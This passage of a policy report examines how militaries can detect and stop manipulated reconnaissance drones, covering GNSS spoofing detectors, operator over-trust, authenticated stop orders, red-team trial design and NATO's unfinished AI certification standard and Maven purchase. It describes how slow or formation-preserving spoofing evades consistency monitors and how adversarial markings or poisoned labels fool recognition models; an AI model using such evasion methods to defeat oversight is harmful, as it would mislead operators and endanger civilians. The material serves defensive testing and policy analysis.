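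They are less useful to the gun crew, because a ten-second pause may be as harmful as switching the gun off. Armies can deal with this by setting different defaults for attack and self-defence. In an attack, the force usually chooses the time, so the default should be to hold fire until someone has checked the suspect information. Against an incoming missile, the default can be to continue unless the evidence of spoofing is strong.

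The duty of precaution still applies in self-defence, because Additional Protocol I counts defensive violence against an enemy as an attack, but self-defence changes which precautions are feasible. The crew should also keep the ability to intervene, which existing systems generally allow. The ICRC notes that militaries have for years used supervised defensive weapons whose operators can cancel or suspend an attack.

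Armies could write these defaults into their rules of engagement, which set out when, where, how and against whom forces may use force. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) stresses that such rules must always comply with the laws of war. It also accuses the US Defense Department of weakening legal oversight, partly by replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Other Allies therefore have reason to ask what the American defaults are before a joint operation. Kunertova recommends that NATO delegate command authority in advance for situations that leave very little time, to avoid both escalation and paralysis. A gun crew would then know before the missile appeared that it could keep firing despite a spoofing alarm.

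An enemy who knows this could try to exploit it, for example by making an airliner look like a missile on the gun's radar. If shooting down an airliner is 20 times as bad as stopping the gun needlessly, the threshold falls from 83% to about 5%, and the crew should stop the gun for an alarm that is 15% likely to be real. So continuing by default is safe only where the gun cannot hit civilians. The ICRC recommends restricting autonomous weapons to such situations and limiting how long they operate and over how wide an area. A commander could apply this by closing the airspace to civilian flights before switching the gun to automatic mode.

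Commanders might also stretch the idea of self-defence. An army could call shelling a distant missile launcher defensive because the launcher might fire later, and use this to justify ignoring a warning about the drone's position. But if the launcher is not about to fire, the army has time to check the coordinates against another source, so the default for attacks should apply.

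## How a manipulated system is detected and stopped, and how to test it

To stop a manipulated drone, someone or something must first notice the manipulation, and a person or a program must then decide to intervene. The order must reach the drone, unless an onboard rule triggers the stop without one, and the drone must enter a safe state. If any of these steps fails, the drone keeps flying its mission on false information.

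### Comparing one sensor with another

The simplest way to notice manipulation is to compare two sensors that measure the same thing. If the drone's satellite receiver puts it on the west bank of a river and its camera shows the east bank below, one of them is wrong. The operator would usually distrust the receiver first, because a radio signal is much easier to fake than the camera's view of the ground.

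The comparison fails if a single deception affects both sides of it. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated groups of drones that check their satellite positions against the measured distances between drones. (GNSS, global navigation satellite system, is the general term for GPS and its equivalents.) If an enemy shifts every drone's position by the same amount, the positions still match the measured distances. One such detector flagged this attack only 1.7% of the time, although its false-alarm rate was set at 5%, so its alarms were not evidence of the attack.

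A receiver can also check the signal itself. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) explains that receivers rapidly turn down their amplification when interference arrives, which can serve as a warning. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (Kriezis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor built from receivers that cost less than $400 each. It measures the total radio power and how far each satellite's signal stands out from the noise. Jamming and spoofing both raise the power, but jamming drowns out the satellite signals, while spoofed signals stand out more than genuine ones could against that much noise.

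### The consistency test in a navigation filter

Many drones combine their sensor readings with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that repeatedly predicts the drone's position and corrects the prediction with a new measurement. The filter starts from its last estimate and adds the movement the accelerometers and gyroscopes have recorded since then. It then compares this predicted position with the one from the satellite receiver.

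Some gap between the two is normal, because both contain errors. The test therefore scales the gap by its expected spread. In a simplified form, with equal errors in every horizontal direction, it is:

q = d² / (s_p² + s_m²)

Here d is the gap in metres, s_p is the typical error of the prediction along each axis, and s_m is the typical error of the measurement. If s_p is 4 metres and s_m is 3, the denominator is 25. A 12-metre gap then gives a q of about 5.8, and a 30-metre gap gives 36.

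The alarm threshold depends on the false-alarm rate the army will accept. If errors without manipulation follow a bell curve, q exceeds a threshold T by chance with probability e^(−T/2). For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, T is about 13.8, so the drone raises an alarm for any gap above 19 metres. It would flag the 30-metre gap and accept the 12-metre one. *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (2025) uses the same method for a receiver's clock, first fixing the false-alarm probability and then making detection as likely as possible.

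At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a drone that checks once a second would raise 3.6 false alarms an hour. Kriezis and colleagues aimed for one in a million per second, or about one every 12 days. Meeting that target would raise the drone's alarm threshold only from 19 metres to 26, so an army can cut false alarms a thousandfold while losing only a little sensitivity. This holds only if the errors follow the bell curve, and large errors are often more common in practice than the curve predicts.

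The test is much weaker against an enemy who shifts the position slowly. Each gap may stay below the threshold, and the filter then uses the false position to make its next prediction. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) found that ordinary filters detected relatively few false positions for this reason. Its own method stops using positions it has already flagged.

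Combining evidence over time also helps. Suppose the gap along one axis is 5 metres to the east at each of 20 checks. Each gap equals the expected spread, so none is suspicious by itself. But without manipulation, the average of 20 independent gaps should have a spread of only 5/√20, or about 1.1 metres. An average of 5 metres is about 4.5 times that, which would almost never happen by chance. Park and Yoo built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of gaps. It detected the slow attack in all 20 simulated runs at every speed they tried, while the autopilot's built-in check raised no alarm.

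### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

No law of motion predicts whether the next vehicle in the picture will be a truck, so the drone's recognition software needs a different check. One approach is to measure how unusual each input is. The developers run ordinary pictures through the model, record the values of many internal features, and count how often each range of values occurs. They can then score a new picture by how rare its values are:

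score = −(1/k) × Σ log P(z_i)

P(z_i) is the share of ordinary pictures with a similar value for feature i, and k is the number of features. If each share is 20%, the score is 1.6 (using natural logarithms). If each is only 0.1%, the score is 6.9, and the drone can warn its operator that the label is unreliable.

*GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* applies this formula to positions rather than pictures. Its detector learns only from unspoofed data, so the developers do not need examples of attacks. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) monitors a learned flight controller's estimates of how well its actions will turn out. Sudden changes in those estimates revealed slow spoofing that conventional detectors missed.

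A high anomaly score does not always indicate an attack, since fresh snow or a new model of truck can also produce one. An enemy with a copy of the model may also be able to adjust the pattern on a tank's roof until the tank looks ordinary on the features that the developers chose.

### How well detection works in trials

The measured rates below all concern satellite navigation, so an army cannot assume they apply to painted tanks. Both live tests took place in a Norwegian village at Jammertest, which *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) describes as the largest field test of its kind.

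| Test | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Park and Yoo, simulated drones | 20 of 20 attacked runs | 1 of 10 clean runs |
| *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*, simulated attacks | 81–96% of false positions | 5–15% |
| The same method, live attacks | 36–54% of false positions | 5–15% |
| Kriezis and colleagues, live spoofing, any alarm | Over 99.5% of the time | 0.1–0.3% of quiet time |
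| The same monitor, correctly labelled as spoofing | 53–67% of the time | 0–0.1% of quiet time |

The drop in detection from 81–96% in simulation to 36–54% in live tests is the best evidence here that simulation can overstate a detector's performance. The method compares satellite positions with positions from Wi-Fi and mobile phone networks, but the village had few networks, so there was often little data to compare. The researchers had also simulated better equipment than the phones they used in Norway. Adding data from the phones' motion sensors raised live detection by up to 32 percentage points.

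These percentages are for single positions, but an attack spans many positions. If each check independently caught 40% of false positions, ten checks would catch 99.4% of attacks. In practice, the misses clustered in long stretches without network positions. False alarms also accumulate. If each check has a 10% chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks have a 65% chance of producing at least one.

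Kriezis and colleagues' monitor almost always detected a problem but often misclassified spoofing as jamming. It correctly identified spoofing 53–67% of the time using the steady signals of a stationary satellite, but at most 3% of the time using ordinary GPS satellites. Some of these errors are less serious than they look, because in two of the seven spoofing tests the receiver never locked on to the false signals. It had lost its position but had not accepted a false one. This matters because a drone's operator should respond differently to a missing position than to a false one.

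### Deciding to intervene

An alarm is useless if the person who receives it trusts the system more than the alarm. In the best-known military case of excessive trust, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the Iraq war in 2003, killing three crew members. Without any enemy deception, the system had classified one aircraft as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

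The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles during the 30-day campaign, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The two friendly aircraft that Patriot engaged were a tiny fraction of those sorties, so operators had seen the software leave friendly aircraft alone thousands of times. But those two aircraft were among only 11 targets in the engagements the board described. As with spoofing alarms, real threats were so rare that even a low error rate made errors a worrying share of the total.

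Besides over-trust, the board blamed a radio identification system that performed very poorly and weak communications that could leave a battery "very much alone". Hawley, in *Patriot Wars*, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. The board recommended that operators have more oversight and control. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that human and machine decisions are hard to balance, since a battery under missile attack has very little time.

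In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested over-trust by asking 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The cadets then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task three years earlier.

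In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those rates include many trials in which the advice was correct and so could not mislead anyone. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Even the cadets made this mistake, although they could check the answer against a guide.

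Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include trials in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, which makes about 519 trials if none are left out, and the published total is 516. But distrust can be deadly, and Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification.

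The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when researchers told them the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they were told testing was still under way. An army that tells operators a detector's real error rates can therefore expect some of them to adjust their trust. But earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more over-trust when automation was constantly accurate, so operators who have seen many correct positions may be slow to question the next one.

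Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, tested what people do when no alarm sounds, which the earlier experiment could not measure. They put 30 student pilots through three spoofing scenarios. The pilots took 46.7 seconds on average to respond, and all appeared to assume at first that an instrument had failed. The most experienced group took 42 seconds and the beginners took 52. A drone flying at 25 metres a second would cover about 1.2 kilometres in 46.7 seconds.

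An operator can mistake manipulation for a broken receiver and still make the right decision, which is to stop using the position it reports. But some of the student pilots started the wrong emergency procedure, and some got into a dangerous situation, such as a steep dive to regain speed that they had not lost. The simulator had no air traffic control or backup systems, so real pilots would have had more help.

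A program can decide in a fraction of a second and does not become complacent, but it acts on false alarms as readily as on real ones. An army could divide the work by having the drone automatically withhold its coordinates from the artillery when an alarm sounds, and then letting the operator decide whether to end the mission.

### Getting the order through

An enemy who spoofs a drone's position may also jam its radio link, so a stop order may not get through when the operator most needs it. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) describes a four-day trial in Alaska in which testers tried to jam both navigation and command links. Five companies took part, and most had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. They struggled at first to follow targets and routes, partly because of the jamming and partly because their technology was immature. Several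 improved during the trial.

An onboard rule can stop a drone when an order to stop does not reach it. The ground station sends a short "continue" message every second, and the drone breaks off its mission if it receives none for a set time. If that limit is 5 seconds, any hill between the drone and its operator could end the mission, but if it is 30 seconds, the drone could fly another 750 metres before it stops. The rule also lets an enemy end missions by jamming, although that usually does less harm than a deceived drone that nobody can stop.

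The drone must also check that each order is genuine, or an enemy could ground a whole fleet with false stop orders. Commonly, the ground station and the drone share a secret key. The ground station uses the key to calculate a short code from each message, and the drone repeats the calculation and accepts the message only if the codes match. Each message also contains a counter, so an enemy cannot record a real order and send it again later. The "continue" messages need the same protection, since an enemy who could forge them could keep the drone flying.

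With this protection, a unit with an outdated key cannot stop the drone. An army can reduce this risk by giving more people the power to stop a drone than to restart it. For example, any friendly unit in the area might hold a key that makes the drone circle, while only the drone's own operator can order it to resume its mission. The software that checks stop orders should also run separately from the navigation and recognition software, so that an intruder who corrupts one does not automatically control the other.

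### Reaching a safe state

A safe state is only as good as the sensors that the drone needs to reach it. For the reconnaissance drone, the main choices are:

| Safe state | What it depends on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep filming but withhold coordinates | A block on outgoing reports | The drone may drift off course |
| Circle | Speed and tilt sensors, fuel | Wind moves the circle |
| Return to base | A correct position | The drone flies to the wrong place |
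| Land at once | A height sensor, clear ground | The enemy captures it, or it hits someone |

Near a border or a town, landing may be safer than circling, because a drone without a reliable position reading cannot correct for wind. In a steady wind of 5 metres a second, its circle would drift 3 kilometres in ten minutes.

A drone can navigate back to base using motion sensors alone, but only for a short time. A constant accelerometer error of b produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, the drone is off by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 kilometres after ten. Gyroscope errors make this worse. The drone could get home from a couple of kilometres away but not from 20.

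Park and Yoo emphasise that an alarm alone does not reveal a drone's true position. They propose giving some drones in a group another source of position data, such as a camera that recognises landmarks, and working out where the others are from the distances between them. In simulation, this reduced the median error to 0.39 metres when false signals had moved the group by about 10 metres.

Live results were much less reliable. In Norway, the three versions of the method that used phone networks, motion sensors or both had a median position error of 31 to 36 metres. Their average error was 244 to 277 metres because the estimates were occasionally very far off, so a drone relying on them would usually get home but might sometimes cross a border.

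### What the steps add up to

Suppose an army finds that its drone and crew notice 90% of manipulated runs. They decide to stop in 80% of those, the order or onboard rule takes effect in 95% of the cases where they decide to stop, and the drone then reaches its safe state 97% of the time. The share of manipulated runs that end safely is:

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.66

Out of 1,000 manipulated runs, 900 would produce an alarm, 720 a decision, 684 an effective order and 663 a safe stop. In the other 337, about a third, the drone would carry on or end up somewhere unsafe, even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time.

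The calculation can also help show where to spend money. The total would rise from 66% to 68% with a perfect safe state, to 74% with perfect detection, and to 83% if the crew always made the right decision. In this example, a clearer alarm and better training could do more good than a better detector. If detection in the field were half as good as in the example, the total would fall to 33% and the spending priority would be different.

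Each step's success rate has to be measured under the same attack, in runs where the earlier steps succeeded. A supplier could instead test detection during spoofing, test the radio link without jamming, and multiply the results. If the enemy also jams the link while spoofing, and this cuts the success of the stop order from 95% to 30%, the true total is 21%. An army should therefore test the whole sequence together at least some of the time.

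### Designing a trial

A trial begins with the drone's use case and the threat model in the contract, which together limit what the testers may try.

A red team, a group that plays the enemy, then looks for the attacks that work best within those limits. Its members should not work for the supplier, and they need time to adapt when an attack fails. This search is a practical way to estimate worst-case error, since a random sample of patterns and signals would probably miss the most harmful ones.

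The testers can introduce false signals in stages. They can begin in software, where thousands of runs cost little, then feed imitation signals into a real receiver through a cable, and finally fly the drone on a range. Transmitting through the air needs care because the signals can affect other devices. Argo and colleagues recount that at a navigation conference in 2017, someone failed to shut off a signal simulator properly, and many smartphones within about 10 metres began to show the wrong date or time. Albon reports that testers in the United States need approval to interfere with GPS or communications.

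After the search, the testers should measure the best attacks again in fresh runs, because the attack that looked strongest among 50 may have done well by chance. They should mix these runs with clean ones in random order and not tell the operators which are which. Operators who expect an attack will notice it sooner than they would on an ordinary day, and without clean runs the testers can't learn how often operators stop a drone that is working properly.

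The software should also stay the same while the testers measure it. In Alaska, the officials wanted to see whether companies could come back the next day with a better solution. That is an excellent way to improve a drone, but the testers should not combine runs from before and after a repair into one success rate, because the repaired drone is a different system.

The results need at least five measures:

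| Measure | What to record | A misleading substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Manipulated runs with an alarm in time to prevent harm | All alarms, however late |
| False alarms | Alarms per hour in clean runs | The percentage of checks, when there is one every second |
| Time to stop | Time from the first false signal to the safe state | The average alone, which hides the slowest runs |
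| Safe states reached | Stops after which the drone reached the safe state and stayed in it | Drones that only started the manoeuvre |
| Missions lost | Clean runs that a person or program ended | Manipulated runs alone |

A test that reported only some of these measures would be easy to pass. A drone could achieve a perfect detection rate by stopping at every gust of wind, or avoid losing any missions to false alarms by never stopping.

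More runs give a more precise estimate of the detection rate. If 270 of 300 manipulated runs produce an alarm in time, the estimate is 90%, give or take about three percentage points. If 27 of 30 do, the estimate is still 90%, but the margin is about 11 points.

### The rule of three

Some parts of the system, such as the stop function, may not fail at all during a trial. That doesn't mean they never fail. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, the testers set this chance at 5%:

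(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, 300 trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time.

They would need 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1%. A single failure in 300 would raise it from 1% to about 1.6%. By the same reasoning, Park and Yoo's 20 detections in 20 runs mean that the true detection rate at the speed they tested could be as low as 86%. Their one false alarm in 10 clean runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from under 1% to about 45%.

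Independent trials are hard to achieve. Testers might fly ten runs at each of 30 combinations of weather, transmitter location and crew. If the ten runs at each combination always have the same result, the testers have 30 independent trials rather than 300, and the limit is about 10%.

The rule also applies only to attacks like those in the trial. It assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the drone will face, but an enemy chooses its attacks. If all 300 trials used printed patterns, they put no limit on the rate of failures caused by false satellite signals. Even within one type of attack, the enemy may find a pattern that the red team missed. A careful certifier would therefore claim only that the failure rate was below 1% for the listed attacks and conditions, with a named version of the software.

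### Testing again after updates and new attacks

Updates to the recognition model or to other parts of the system can make all of this evidence out of date. For example, a new filter setting that reduces false alarms may also let through slow spoofing that the old setting caught.

Repeating 300 flights after every update would be expensive, so testers can match the effort to the change. After every update, they can replay recorded attacks to the new software on a test bench, which takes hours rather than weeks. If the update changes the model's weights, the navigation filter or the stop function, they should also fly new trials. Sixty flights without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 5%, but that may be enough until a larger trial is possible. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from the US Congress's audit office, found that Pentagon policies for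 the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely did not reflect such repeated testing.

Systems also need retesting when the enemy adopts new techniques. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* notes that detectors trained on labelled attacks are limited because spoofing keeps evolving. Such a detector may miss most new attacks even if it still scores very well on old ones.

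Defences can change just as quickly. Park and Yoo published their attack on groups of drones in August 2026. By November, *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) had presented a way to detect such attacks from small differences in how the false signals reach each drone. In its simulations, the strength of the evidence falls with the square of the transmitter's distance, so it is a quarter as strong at ten kilometres as at five. The evidence is also about 123 times stronger for a 300-metre group of drones than for a 90-metre one.

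An army that adopted this detector would have to test it at the distances in its threat model and with its own formations. If the enemy later obtained a transmitter with twice the range, the army would have to update the threat model and test again.

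## NATO's certification standard and test centres

In October 2022, NATO defence ministers created the Data and AI Review Board, whose first task was to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. The standard could help armies without their own testers, which may prefer to buy drones that somebody else has certified. The board started work on it on 7 February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year. As of 30 November 2026, NATO's public timeline still showed only that the work had started.

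### What the board may do

Each member country nominates one person to the board. NATO allows nominees from government, universities, companies and civil society, with expertise ranging from computer science to philosophy. According to NATO (2023), the representatives at the first meeting included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics experts. Such a group is well suited to deciding what "appropriate" human-machine interaction means. But finding a marking that hides a tank from a drone takes weeks of work in a laboratory, which NATO's published description of the board does not mention.

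The board writes toolkits, guides responsible AI within the NATO Enterprise and shares its work with Allies, who are not required to use it. Within the Enterprise, the people who run AI projects "periodically complete self-assessments" on how well they follow the six principles, so each team is the first to judge its own project. NATO's description does not mention any power to test a system, halt a project or name one that falls short.

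Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, described the board in stronger terms, saying that it provides guidance and sets limits, according to the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*. The certification standard is the clearest way for the board to set a binding limit, because Enterprise bodies have to comply with it "once issued". Until then, the board can advise them and collect their self-assessments.

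### Whether the board finished the standard

In October 2022, NATO said the standard would include quality controls and risk mitigation, and would help align "new AI and data projects" with the principles. The word "new" leaves it unclear whether a drone already in service would need a certificate after a software update. Four months later, NATO described a standard for industries and institutions across the alliance. It would turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances, notably in terms of governability, traceability and reliability".

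The deadline passed without a public announcement that the standard was complete. In May 2024, Nguyen listed the board's creation among NATO's milestones and described standards as part of the board's work, but did not list a finished standard. That July, NATO's revised AI strategy still listed certification among the matters NATO needed to understand better. This suggests that the board's standard was unfinished, but does not prove it, because the passage concerns testing services across the alliance.

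NATO's innovation page, updated on 30 November 2026, is the latest evidence of the standard's status. Its timeline records that work on the standard began in February 2023 but does not record its completion. The timeline also includes minor events such as the opening of a regional office in London and the launch of a web portal, so NATO would probably have included a finished standard had it wanted to publicise one.

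The board may have finished the standard and kept it internal. Enterprise bodies could then use it, but this would defeat much of the purpose NATO stated in 2023. A company can't design a drone to meet a standard it has never seen, and a certificate will do little to build public trust if the public doesn't know what it certifies.

### The tools that exist

Johnson and Hanna (2024), in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, a presentation by two US defence officials, reported that the Pentagon had developed a version of its Responsible AI Toolkit for NATO. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* that autumn, Matthew Johnson, the toolkit's chief architect, said that the Pentagon and NATO had developed the version together and matched it to NATO's principles, and that it was not public.

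The American original, an interactive checklist, is public and gives a fair idea of what the NATO version may contain. A project team works through six classes of activity, records each problem as a "statement of concern" and tracks it for the life of the system. An accompanying guide treats risk as a function of likelihood and consequence, and a database lists more than 70 tools that might help. Some questions are "gates", which the team should consider before moving to the next phase of development.

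For the reconnaissance drone, the team might record the concern that a painted marking could hide a tank, make a test specialist responsible for it and choose a tool for generating such markings. This makes the danger harder to forget. But Johnson and Hanna call the gates "recommended considerations", so a team could apparently pass one with the concern unresolved. The US Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* offers users "a wide array of considerations", which is much looser than a pass mark. Tradewind AI, the site that hosts the toolkit, also hosts a similar American product, the AI Assurance Toolkit, and describes it as a "self-evaluation resource".

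NATO has been more open about data. In August 2025, it released a Data Quality Framework with measurable indicators such as accuracy, completeness and timeliness, and aligned it with the six principles. The framework could help partly against poisoned training data. If an enemy labels a picture of a truck "car", the picture can still be complete, recent and unique, and developers would find the inaccuracy only if somebody compared the label with the picture. The framework's guidance on tracking where data came from may be more useful, because it could help developers trace doctored pictures to their supplier.

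### Checking a process and testing a product

NATO decided from the start that the certification standard would be a "process standard", meaning that a certifier checks whether the developers followed the right procedure. For the drone, this could mean checking that they wrote down a use case and a threat model, named a responsible person, ran tests and planned to repeat them after updates. In a product test, the certifier would instead attack one drone running one version of its software and record what happens.

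A process standard has three advantages for NATO. The same procedure can cover both payroll software and a drone, which no single product test could do. Developers can follow it from the first day, when a redesign still costs little. It is also better suited to software that gets updated, since a product certificate applies to a version that the supplier may replace a month later.

However, a team can follow every step and still build a fragile drone. If the procedure requires a test against "adversarial markings", a team could comply by testing only random patterns, even though Woo and Lee's optimised patterns did more damage.

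The value of a certificate depends largely on how many fragile products receive one. Suppose companies offer 100 drone designs, of which 40 are sound, meaning they can withstand the attacks in the buyer's threat model, and 60 are fragile. A process check certifies 36 of the sound designs, but also 45 of the fragile ones because their developers did the paperwork properly. Of the 81 certified designs, 44% are sound, barely more than the 40% expected from choosing at random. If a product test instead certifies 38 of the sound designs and 6 of the fragile ones, 86% of the certified designs are sound.

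The board could narrow this gap and keep a process standard by making a product test part of the procedure. It could require developers to hire an independent red team, agree on a pass mark before testing and withhold the system if it fails. NATO has not disclosed whether the board intends to do this, and the term "process standard" could describe either a demanding procedure or a checklist.

### Security certification and accreditation

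The board's standard also differs from the security certification that NATO called for in 2021, which would start from an analysis of the threat. The board's task covers all six principles, including lawfulness and bias mitigation. Reliability includes security and robustness, so the standard and the certification could overlap, but NATO does not connect them in its announcements about the board.

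*Cybersecurity Standards According to NATO Requirements*, a report from Mykolas Romeris University in Lithuania, describes accreditation, NATO's existing security check for information systems. A designated authority must formally certify that a system meets NATO's security requirements before anyone may deploy it on infrastructure the alliance controls. The three main policies behind these requirements are classified or restricted, so the report relies on public documents and academic literature.

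The publicly known requirements include encryption, access controls, security clearances and incident response plans. Some equipment must also be certified not to leak information through its electromagnetic emissions. These measures would make it harder for an intruder to replace the drone's recognition model but, like cyber defence in general, would not stop an enemy from fooling the model by painting a tank.

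| | Review board's standard | Security certification promised in 2021 | Existing accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | The six principles | Interference with AI | Protecting NATO's information and systems |
| Method | Checks on procedure | Threat analysis and security audits | Approval by a designated authority |
| Would it reveal that a painted tank fools the drone? | Only if the procedure includes such a test | Yes, if the threat analysis covers it | Probably not |
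| Is it compulsory before use? | For the NATO Enterprise, once issued | Not specified | Yes, on NATO-controlled infrastructure |
| Public status | No completion announced | No completion announced | In use |

Accreditation could be a good way to require AI testing because projects cannot skip it. An accreditation authority could demand the results of a deception trial along with proof of encryption. In its January 2026 Digital Strategy, NATO plans to adapt its "operational and security accreditation processes", but it lists this under faster adoption of innovation and links it to a "fail fast, learn faster" approach. The authorities are therefore more likely to face pressure for quicker approvals than for more tests.

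### "Unnecessary barriers"

The review board has faced the same pressure since its creation. NATO instructed it to ensure that its work does "not raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

There are sound reasons for this instruction. Soldiers who have to wait two years for a reconnaissance drone must find the enemy's tanks by more dangerous means. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) warns that without appropriate assurance, forces may use a system while it is still unsafe, or so late that they miss valuable opportunities. The British Army, quoted in the same report, wants careful planning but governance that is not "overly bureaucratic". Existing assessments can also overwhelm a small team, as Johnson and Hanna noted, and a start-up with 12 employees may well have the best drone.

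The word "unnecessary" is a problem because NATO did not say who decides which barriers are necessary. A mistake in removing a barrier also takes longer to notice than a mistake in keeping one. If the board demands a spoofing trial, the project manager can point to the three-month delay at once, but if it does not, the harm may appear only when an enemy turns on a transmitter, perhaps years later. A board that hears mostly about delays will tend to find too many barriers unnecessary.

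The instruction also does not justify going without a standard. The UK Ministry of Defence reports that its detailed AI policy, published in 2024, let teams proceed with more confidence and helped companies understand what the ministry required. The ministry is assessing its own policy, so the claim deserves some caution, but it is plausible because a supplier that does not know what evidence a buyer will want may prepare the wrong evidence, or none.

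A shared standard could even remove barriers. Johnson told Breaking Defense that if two countries' processes are aligned, one may not need to repeat the other's certification. This could save nine assessments for a drone that ten Allies want to buy. But a weakness the first assessors missed could also end up in ten armies, so mutual recognition makes sense only if the first assessment is demanding. An Ally that receives only a completed checklist would be wise to run its own attack trial.

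### The Maven purchase

NATO's purchase of the Maven Smart System illustrates how much the public learns about an assessment when the NATO Enterprise itself buys AI. Maven, software from the American company Palantir, combines data from many sources and helps staff plan operations and select targets. NATO's Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) completed the purchase on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which is responsible for NATO's military operations. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) reports that the procurement took six months from setting out the requirement to acquiring the system, and was among the fastest in NATO's history. The agency expected the command to start using Maven within 30 days of the 14 April announcement.

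The 2021 commitments cover this purchase. A NATO agency bought the system for a NATO command, so the matter was NATO's responsibility rather than a sovereign member's. The commitments include a promise to assess risks or impacts before deploying AI. In its announcement, NCIA did not mention the six principles, the review board or any such assessment. It said that Maven lets commanders use AI "safely and securely", but gave no evidence.

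Other public statements add little. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* reports that NATO's military headquarters told the defence publication Janes that the Allies had agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition and that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine member countries. Use in nine countries is decent evidence that the software runs and that staff find it helpful, but poor evidence that it resists deception, unless an enemy tried to deceive it there and somebody recorded the result. DefenseScoop reported that neither party commented on the deal's terms, so it is also unknown whether the contract requires tests against manipulation.

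NATO may have done an assessment and kept it confidential, as military organisations often do. If NATO followed the rules that MRU describes, Maven must also have gone through security accreditation, since it has access to NATO's classified network. But the review board's standard could not have been much of an obstacle, because it was almost 15 months overdue when NATO bought Maven, and the duty to comply starts only when the board issues it.

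Deception matters for Maven because Maven combines reports from other systems. If a spoofed drone reports a tank three kilometres from where it really is, the error can enter a shared picture that many headquarters use, and the staff there may not know that the position came from a single satellite receiver. A useful assessment would feed Maven a mix of true and false reports and measure how many of the false ones the staff catch before they recommend a strike.

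They may have little time to catch them. Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026), a summary of Dutch reporting, notes that the US military used Maven on a large scale in its attacks on Iran. The academic Jessica Dorsey called the system's speed worrying and pointed to 5,000 targets hit in 96 hours. That averages one every 69 seconds, although many teams would have shared the work and the figure does not show how many targets Maven helped select.

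Some people within NATO have been cautious. Janes quoted Vice Admiral Morley as saying "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". He wanted AI to support decisions under clear constraints and urged care over how data enters and leaves the system. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025) directs NATO exercises. In August 2025, it was training its staff to use Maven, which it called NATO's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting. Its exercises would be a good place to inject false reports as a test.

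Maven reached full operating capability in June 2026, according to Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews and values the deal at €480 million. In October 2026, Palantir executive Louis Mosley said that neither the company nor the US government could switch off NATO's system. He meant to reassure Europeans who feared losing access to it. The governability principle concerns whether NATO's own staff can disengage Maven when it misbehaves and withdraw bad recommendations it has already sent out, which Mosley's statement does not settle.

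### DIANA's test centres

NATO has been far more successful at assembling test centres than at publishing what they should test for. In March 2024, DIANA, its accelerator for defence start-ups, announced an expansion from 90 affiliated test centres to 182, in 28 member countries, according to NATO.

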